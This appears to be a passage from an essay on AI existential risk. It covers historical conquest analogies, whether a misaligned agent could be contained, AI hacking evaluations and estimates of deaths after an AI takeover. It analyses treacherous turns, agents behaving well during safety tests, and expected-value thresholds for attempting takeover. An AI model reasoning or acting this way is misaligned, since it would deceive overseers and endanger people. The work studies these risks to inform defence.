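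### Coexistence and conquest

A species can be far more powerful and intelligent than another and still leave it alive. Those who expect coexistence can find many examples in nature. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim safely into the mouths of predators to clean their teeth. People could wipe out most bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops. People generally just keep their distance from jellyfish.

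However, counting such cases doesn't give a probability for AI, because the rate of peaceful coexistence depends on which species one counts, and there are vastly more kinds of plankton than kinds of large mammal. Many of the species that people ignore also survive only because people have not found a use for their habitats. Forest animals have often done badly when people wanted the land for farming, though nobody bore them any ill will. Bees are in a better position because their work would be expensive for people to replace, and human workers would have to meet the same condition.

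Two Spanish conquests provide better evidence about p, and they count against the assumption that a small force must have a small chance of success. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and within about two years the Aztec capital had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Neither was strong enough to win by force alone. Cortés had many thousands of local allies, Pizarro arrived after a civil war, and both benefited from diseases that had killed much of the population. An AI system wouldn't have the same advantages, but it might also find divided opponents and people willing to help it.

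What conquerors did next often depended on what they wanted. The Spanish needed labour in the mines and fields, so they ruled and exploited the people who survived. Being useful to a conqueror may thus save people's lives without leaving them free. Settlers in Australia mostly wanted land for grazing, and the Aboriginal people who lived on it were in the way. An AI system that is short of workers resembles the Spanish in this respect, and one that is short of energy resembles the settlers.

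The division of Africa in the late nineteenth century suggests that rival AI systems could restrain one another without protecting people. The rival European powers feared war with one another and settled many of their claims by negotiation, usually without asking the Africans whose land they were dividing. Most African states were not part of the balance of power, so it did not protect them.

The English East India Company is the closest historical parallel to the proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts. It spent its early decades in India mainly as a trader, under agreements with local rulers who could have expelled it. By 1765 it had its own army and the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The parallel isn't exact, since the Company had a European state behind it and the Mughal Empire was breaking up. But its trading partners could have gained from every early bargain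 and still ended up under its rule, because trade also helped pay for its forts and soldiers. Salib and Goldstein's limits on what AI systems may buy address this danger if people can still enforce them once the systems are rich.

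## Whether a misaligned agent could be contained

An agent that would gain by taking control may still be unable to take it. Containment means limiting what an agent can do, whatever it wants. People might cut it off from the internet, run it on weaker hardware, or set triggers that shut it down when it does something suspicious. For catastrophe to follow, an agent that wants control has to get past these limits, and do so in a way that people can't recover from.

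### Good behaviour before the agent is strong

People usually come to trust a machine by watching it work well. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines how this habit could mislead them. Driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, and they let it out because it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. By then, large industries depend on the technology, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the system cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough.

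*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to that of Shakespeare's King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him. The two eldest professed great love, then turned on him once they had the land.

A safety test might reveal little about a misaligned agent. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and 99 percent of safe systems pass the test but only 20 percent of dangerous ones do. A system that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous systems know to behave well during the test, and 95 percent of them pass, the chance is nearly 10 percent, about what it was before the test.

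An agent that later seizes control need not have been pretending to cooperate. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, explains that an agent may simply prefer trade and cooperation until it can take what it wants by force. Suppose it values control at 100, failure at 0 and its best benign option at 40. Without any change in its values, it will behave well until its chance of success passes 40 percent, because above that point attempting a takeover has a higher expected value than the benign option. Bostrom also describes an agent with no early plan to betray anyone. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

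An agent that plans ahead can carry out a treacherous turn only if its abilities develop in the right order. It must be good at hiding its aims before it has any that it needs to hide, and it must judge correctly when it is strong enough to win. An agent that develops gradually might hide its aims badly or act too soon, and people would then learn that it was misaligned. The treacherous turn is therefore most plausible if capability grows in large jumps, or if people ignore the early failures.

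### Why a useful system is hard to confine

Software can run faster than a brain, and people can copy it. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in about a week. If someone checks on it once a day, it has the equivalent of seven weeks alone between checks. Copies give an agent more chances to get out. If a safeguard has a 99.9 percent chance of holding against each of 1,000 copies, and the failures are independent, the chance that it holds against all of them is only 37 percent. Identical copies would probably succeed or fail together, so a good safeguard might do much better and a flawed one much worse. Once a copy is running on computers that its developers don't control, switching off the original doesn't stop the copy.

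People could prevent a misaligned system from causing harm by sealing it off completely, but then it would be useless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers, who thinks that a simulated world from which no information can escape "is impossible, or at least pointless". Even a system that can only answer yes or no can affect the world while contained, since twenty such answers are enough to pick one design out of a million, which people might then build.

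Competition makes strict containment harder to maintain. A company that lets its AI systems send messages, spend money and change software will usually get more work out of them than a company that checks every action. If customers reward the extra output, the careful company has to relax its rules or lose business. Containment also has to work at every developer that has a dangerous system, so whether it succeeds may depend most on the least careful developer.

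Grace, however, argues that an AI system whose motives nobody can check is a poor choice for important jobs, so owners have a reason to give those jobs to people or simpler software. This incentive is probably too weak to make companies careful enough when other people would bear most of the damage.

### A proof that no perfect safety test exists

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Its argument relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

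To see why, suppose that someone had such a procedure. They could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and would stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect halting with harm. They take any program T and input I, and construct a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so:

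HaltHarm(T, I) harms people if and only if T halts on I

If someone had a test that could always tell whether a program would harm people, they could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on input I. They could do this for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such test exists.

For example, a program might check each even number above 2 until it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, and then cause harm. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries. A perfect test would have to settle every question of this kind.

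To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether the machine will do harm then includes predicting whether any given program will do harm. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would require the perfect test, so they conclude that nobody can compute one.

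### Testing particular systems

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single test works for all programs, and people need to know only about the programs they intend to run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Anyone can see that a program that prints one sentence and stops is harmless, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires.

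Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even an AI that could run any program wouldn't necessarily be likely to run every one. A person with a pencil and enough paper could work through any program by hand, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and others can often predict their choices.

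The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires a strategy to allow everything harmless. Suppose a filter lets an agent act only if the filter can prove within an hour that the action is safe. If its description of harm is correct, it never allows a harmful action, though it blocks many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, or proofs about the container itself. A program that limits which computers an agent can reach may be far simpler than the agent, and therefore much easier to verify. However, verifying that program doesn't show whether a medicine the agent designs is safe to take.

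The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent or having bad goals. It applies to every machine that can run any program, including an ordinary laptop with enough memory and a superintelligence that shared all our values. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a misaligned agent would be harder to contain than these machines. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that nobody can prove in general that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero.

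They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, and this doubt is more worrying than the theorem. An agent that wanted to get out would look for the rare cases in which a safety check fails, which a phone app doesn't do. A check that fails on one in a million ordinary programs could fail much more often on programs that an agent had chosen in order to pass it. CSER also warns that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice. That is an engineering problem that people may or may not solve, and the halting problem doesn't settle whether they will.

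### Whether intelligence is enough to win

An agent that escaped would still have to overcome everyone else. Many people think it would, because humans dominate less intelligent animals, but Grace thinks this misunderstands human success. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he can use knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built over thousands of years.

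Grace adds that building the first atomic bombs took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat more intelligent than one person is therefore unlikely to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

The argument is convincing for a single agent of roughly human ability, but it weakens as the number of agents grows. If one copy can do a scientist's thinking, 100,000 copies can do the thinking for a very large weapons programme. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She thinks they probably couldn't take over the world if their combined ability only slightly exceeded von Neumann's, but probably could if it matched that of a million human civilizations.

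She also argues that intelligence often matters less than other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters. An AI system might have no money, vote, legal rights or allies, and its wages might go to its owner.

Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 91 percent of the available points, so a moderate difference in skill can be decisive in a direct contest. But both players start with the same pieces, and a champion who started with only a king and a few pawns would lose to many amateurs. A misaligned agent might likewise start with far fewer resources than the people trying to contain it. Much then depends on how many resources people give it, and competition gives them reasons to give it many.

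Grace's most general objection is that the argument for catastrophe would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, but they haven't taken over the world. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to carry out a terrible plan or tell others about it. Grace says that the argument should then mention this difference. Doing so makes the argument more precise, because an AI system is restrained in much the same way as a company only while it still needs human staff.

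### Work that thinking can't speed up

Many plans include steps that take a long time however fast the planner thinks. Suppose a new weapon would take people ten years to develop, with four years spent thinking and six spent building and testing. An agent that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the thinking in about two weeks, but the project would still take just over six years, and people would have that long to notice the factories. Grace describes a future, as a possibility rather than a forecast, in which AI makes science extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine isn't one of them.

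Some problems also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and Grace suspects that even an excellent AI couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But she guesses that the areas that will matter leave a lot of room for improvement. Contests are a likely example, since an agent only has to do better than its opponents.

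These physical limits would slow an agent down, but it might find ways around some of them. It could design better tests so that it needed fewer, pay people to do the physical work, or choose a plan that requires hardly any. Hacking requires no new factory, which is one reason it is a good test of how much protection the physical limits provide.

### Defenders who also have AI

Any estimate of whether an agent could defeat people should assume that those people have the best AI tools of the time. Grace notes that an AI artist whose speed would have seemed astonishing in 2015 would hardly be faster than a person using the art software of late 2022. If people always have tools almost as good as the agent, its advantage may stay small. A commenter on her essay replies that two AI systems working together would beat a person working with one, because the person would be the slowest part of the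 team. The person's slowness is a serious problem in fast contests, but less so in decisions that take weeks anyway.

Computer security offers some evidence. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and usually loses little if it hasn't. A defender can't tell as easily whether a repair has worked, and a mistaken repair to a system in use can do as much damage as an attack. A person therefore has to consider each step of the defence and take responsibility for it.

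By September 2026, software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In late November, however, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new, so organizations could have prevented many of the attacks with ordinary precautions. The attackers were people using AI as a tool, not AI systems acting for themselves.

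Chismon's reasoning applies only partly to containment. A developer can pause an experimental system without interrupting anyone's service, and can design the environment it runs in to be secure. But developers make mistakes, and models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Once hospitals and banks rely on a system, shutting it down also does harm, so its developer faces the same problem as other defenders. The defenders' own AI systems must also be trustworthy, or they may become a second problem for the people relying on them.

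### Gradual progress and sudden results

If AI systems become dangerous slowly, people may have time to learn from small failures. Grace knows of no strong reason to expect a sudden leap in capability at about the human level. AI can help build better AI, but this feedback can be slow, and technology has long helped people improve technology. She describes a future in which AI does most of the world's thinking only after several decades, when people already have long experience of stopping its attempts to gain power.

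Recent progress in hacking has been much faster than that. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the tasks that models can complete by how long human experts would need for them, though it calls this an inexact guide to performance. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold, and newer models have exceeded the projections.

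In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, though their safeguards were off, no defenders were at work, and a setup error gave them a head start. AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

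An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed that test every time, so the change looks like a sudden leap. Other measurements make it look more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on another set of hacking challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
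| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of the work, and neither model solved a challenge at the highest level.

Steady improvement in each part of a task can produce a sudden improvement in the whole. The network attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed requires 32 steps. If a model had to succeed at every step and got only one try at each, a 90 percent success rate per step would let it complete the attack about 3 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step it would succeed 38 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it would succeed 72 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can often try again. But a takeover would also consist of many steps, so people who waited to see a nearly successful one might get very little warning. They would learn more by measuring how well systems perform the separate steps.

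Even good measurements may not leave much time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that, based on a few days of internal tests before Astra's release, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability. The tests gave a warning, so a complete surprise isn't inevitable. But Grace's hope of learning over decades looks much less realistic for hacking than when she wrote in 2022. Progress may still be slower where agents need factories, laboratories or people's trust.

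### How partial containment helps

Containment can reduce risk without being perfect. A safeguard that an agent could defeat half the time still halves its chance of success on any plan that has to get past it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that capability can grow faster than control for a while without disaster, if the safeguards were more than strong enough to begin with. They also warn that blocking one route to catastrophe lowers the risk from that route only, since others may remain open and several safeguards may share a weakness.

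Suppose an agent has to get past three safeguards, and each would stop it nine times in ten. If they fail independently, the agent gets past all three about once in a thousand attempts. But if there is a 5 percent chance that it has some ability that defeats all three, its overall chance is just above 5 percent. A fourth safeguard might lower that chance a lot, but only if it doesn't share the same weakness.

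Closing routes also gives an agent's inhibitions, its objections to what it would have to do on the way, more influence over its choice. Take the agent that values control at 100, failure at 0 and its best benign option at 40, and suppose that it has three possible routes to control:

| Route | Chance of success | Inhibitions | Value of trying | Value of trying without inhibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
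| Quiet and bloodless | 90% | 5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Deceiving its operators | 60% | 20 | 48 | 60 |
| Killing people | 50% | 70 | 15 | 50 |

While the quiet route is open, the agent's inhibitions make almost no difference. If people close it, the agent still gains more from deception than from behaving well. If they also make deception impossible, killing is the only route left, and the agent does better by behaving well. An agent without inhibitions would still try to kill unless people reduced its chance of success to below 40 percent. Imperfect containment and imperfect training can therefore together restrain an agent that neither could restrain alone.

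Tighter limits can also backfire, because they may take away things the agent wants. Suppose an agent with no inhibitions values taking control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and a benign option worth 40, so it behaves. Its developers then confine it so strictly that its chance falls to 15 percent, but its benign option is now worth only 10. The agent now has reason to try to take control, because the attempt has an expected value of 15. Unless the developers can bring the chance below 10 percent, they would be safer leaving the agent more of what it wants.

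## What would happen to people after an AI takeover

If containment fails, AI systems might take control of the world and still leave people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in many places and some could adapt to conditions that killed most others.

Whether people survive a takeover also doesn't determine whether it is an existential catastrophe. If everyone lives in comfort but people never regain any influence over their future, the takeover may well be an existential catastrophe, even though it kills nobody. If a takeover instead kills half of humanity, about four billion people, but the survivors win back control and rebuild, it is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity keeps its long-term prospects.

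### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that such an AI wouldn't hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. With more energy early on, the AI could spread sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

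The AI might not ignore us, even though space contains vastly more energy than Earth. Soares argues that it could use both, and that harvesting the biosphere would be worthwhile whenever it yielded more energy than it used. The AI could also kill everyone without touching Earth. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, Earth would freeze.

The AI would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival AI, and Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in a comment on the essay. He thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources on security.

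Christiano thinks people are most likely to die in a conflict between AI systems. As a group, AI systems would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days faster, but one of them could get a much larger share of resources than its rivals that way, so any that slowed down for people's sake would fall behind. A weak AI system might also kill many people during the takeover, perhaps by carrying out threats. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

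Greater capability both lowers and raises the risk to people. A stronger AI is less threatened by them and has less need to kill them to take over, but it can also transform the planet faster afterward.

### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds to people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He grants that sparing Earth would be cheap. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's radius R, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light is spread over a whole sphere, so the share that reaches Earth is:

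πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would lose less than half a billionth of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. If he gave away $77 at a time for random purposes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

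Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault spends or gives away $77 when he wants to, and his wealth explains very little about when that is. The same holds for a superintelligence. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, but a larger one wouldn't give it a reason to want that.

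Commenters on the essay found Arnault an unfortunate example, since he has given roughly $100 million to charity. That share of his wealth is more than a million times the share of the AI's energy that the sunlight would take up. Arnault gave to causes he cared about, so his giving doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it shows how little an AI would have to care about people to leave them the sunlight.

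Another commenter answers that earlier AI models, other species and even the hominids who first used fire might have equally good claims to such a favour. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because an AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources could satisfy a million claims if each required a billionth.

Even if one superintelligence didn't want all the sunlight, Yudkowsky expects someone to build a more ambitious one eventually, because companies want systems that persist with hard problems. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. It is therefore plausible that some AI system would want everything, though more modest systems might stop it if they were stronger.

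### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people merely because it would lose little by doing so, but he thinks the small loss means even a tiny preference would decide the matter. He guesses that sparing people would reduce an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that loss would come from delay, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. He thinks a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth is a much more likely danger than a Dyson sphere.

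People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting nature, sparing strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be as messy as people's, and there are many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

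Soares replies that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling people, but would probably build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. He compares this with people who love nature but would still change it to end the suffering of wild animals.

He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their 2025 book. They offer several scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

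The examples make a good life under such an AI look less likely than survival, since people stay alive in several of them. Christiano could also answer that an AI might care about what existing people want for themselves. But even human respect for others' wishes has limits. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one commenter imagines aliens whose morality requires them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. The commenter predicts that many people would demand intervention, however strongly the aliens objected.

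Someone else in the debate questions whether caring slightly about humanity would lead an AI to spare it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth. If it valued each galaxy at 1 and humanity's survival at 0.5, it would take the extra galaxy, however many it already had.

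Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it was. He points out that people often care in this way, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter doubts that ordinary AI training would produce this attitude.

So the fact that sparing Earth would take few resources protects people only if the AI cares in Greenblatt's sense. If the AI instead compares humanity with whatever else it could do with a galaxy, the size of the universe doesn't help people.

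### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone beyond recognition without consent, or copies their mind into a computer when they wouldn't accept this on reflection. He divides the risk among three causes:

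| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. Greenblatt guesses that about 35 percent of people would die in the remaining cases, so the total is:

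0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The most important number, which isn't in the table, is the 85 percent chance Greenblatt gives that AI systems with complete power would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. Without one, he thinks they would end up killing everyone, mostly through industrial growth. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, which leaves a 68 percent chance that they have one and it is enough. A slight reason might fail because the AI is too impatient to wait a month, is racing other systems, or never gets round to helping, as people rarely get round to their least important aims. The odds improve a little because some AI systems might care much more about keeping people alive.

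One reader would put the chance that an AI has even a slight reason to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt's reasoning would then imply that nearly everyone dies in at least 85 percent of takeovers, so their disagreement is almost entirely about that one probability.

In the later debate, Greenblatt breaks this input down. He gives a 35 percent chance that AI systems would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade would provide a reason, assuming that the AI systems care about such trade and nobody pays them more for something else. If those assumptions hold and the two reasons are independent, the chance of having at least one is:

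1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

Most of this hope comes from possible trade between the AI and aliens it expects to meet, or distant agents it can't communicate with but whose choices it can predict (acausal trade), rather than with people. If some of these partners valued human survival, the AI might keep people alive in return for something it wanted. This seems a weak basis for an 85 percent estimate, because nobody knows whether such partners exist, and one commenter argues that they might prefer stored copies of people to living ones.

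It is hard to estimate how many people would die during the takeover. Greenblatt observes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI quietly gaining power could provoke a stronger response by killing people early. Commenters reply that coup leaders usually want a population to govern and foreigners to trade with, while an AI may need neither. That difference seems important once the AI has its own factories, but until then it may still need human workers and allies.

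Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative, and his estimates have changed considerably. In 2023, in the discussion of Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to about a third when someone questioned it. After publishing the 2025 estimates, he became somewhat more pessimistic, raising the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 percent and the chance that it would cause something like extinction to about 25 percent.

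He also thinks such revisions should rarely change what anyone does about AI, because the survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of the future. By his published figures, people would survive three out of four takeovers. Carlsmith put the chance that full disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95 percent. Someone who accepted both numbers would have to conclude that about 93 percent of the takeovers people survive would still be existential catastrophes.

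### Survival without control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over others from power to do things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power by definition. But someone can gain power to do things without taking it from others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and opportunities, and her patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns power to do things. To conclude that people would be disempowered, one also has to show that these systems would take what people need or use their power against people.

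Bales then separates three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

People could suffer some of the harms of an AI takeover without the others. A rich AI system might direct people's work by paying them and deny them a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. On some accounts that would be domination, but people could still live well. Bales thinks large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement become plausible mainly if AI systems have long-term goals that require vast resources.

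Domination might also be temporary. An AI has a reason to rule people only while it can control them but still needs their labour or is threatened by their resistance. Once neither was true, it might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest. Bales mostly leaves aside how bad each form would be, but a period of domination that ended with people free and their prospects intact would fall short of existential catastrophe. But an AI with no use for people would also have less reason to avoid harming them, so they could end up worse off than they were under its rule.

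The hardest case to judge is one in which people keep Earth and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. This could happen because the systems care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that deter an attack on Earth. People could then run their own affairs but would have almost no say in what happened elsewhere.

The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, so if the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it, confining humanity to one star would forfeit almost all of that value. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this view and call such a future a cosmic-scale tragedy. Someone who cares mainly about living people, their descendants and their culture might think humanity had kept most of what mattered. Bales notes that how much would be lost depends partly on whether morality always demands more resources, and partly on what the AI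 systems do with the resources they have.

People might also survive in conditions worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might mistreat people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to want to harm people for such reasons, but such mistreatment could happen even if few people died.

### Whether a future run by AI systems could be good

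Thorstad lists several ways to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. One might think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants would suffer, or that our replacements could be wiser and more numerous than us. The first view makes the loss of future generations less important, but it gives no reason to dismiss the deaths of people already alive.

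Some leading AI researchers and executives support the third. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asks whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". They also cite a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

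*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people dismiss a future run by misaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximizer. Real systems need not have such strange or random preferences, according to the post, and a system trained on human writing might want much of what people want. A critic replies that people with control of the future might become more altruistic if they thought hard about how to use that control. The critic concedes, however, that none of their arguments makes a clear and strong case that misaligned AI would be less valuable.

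Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they argue that an AI built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI achieves its complex goals by filling galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows, but its universe contains no conscious being to enjoy them.

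The parable doesn't show that such an outcome is likely, but it illustrates why defenders of AI successors have to show that an AI's goals would lead it to create good lives, or at least leave room for others to do so. It isn't enough for the AI to be conscious, since one contented mind could fill the universe with lifeless machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that didn't value other ways of living could prevent them from ever arising, so someone who hopes for a great variety of minds has a reason not to give it complete control.

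Killing everyone alive would also be a terrible wrong, even if their replacements flourished. People who want worthy successors don't have to accept those deaths, because humanity could wait until it knew how to build such successors. Greenblatt estimates that a month's delay would reduce the resources an expanding AI civilization could ultimately reach by well under a billionth. At that rate, a 50-year delay would reduce them by less than a millionth.

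## Capable agents whose values match human values

Power seems dangerous only when someone uses it incompetently or for bad ends. A highly capable agent makes few mistakes, so if it also wants what people want, it should be safe however powerful it becomes. It would still find money, computing power and its own survival useful, but for curing diseases and preventing wars. It would object to killing people for the same reasons we do.

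This is the strongest argument that matching values are enough. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as a match and whose values the agent has to match.

### What counts as a match

People's present preferences are the simplest standard, but giving people what they ask for does not always help them. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to choose box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

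People's preferences can also change. The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes static alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as people change their minds. An agent that matched today's values perfectly could become misaligned if people's values changed and its goals did not.

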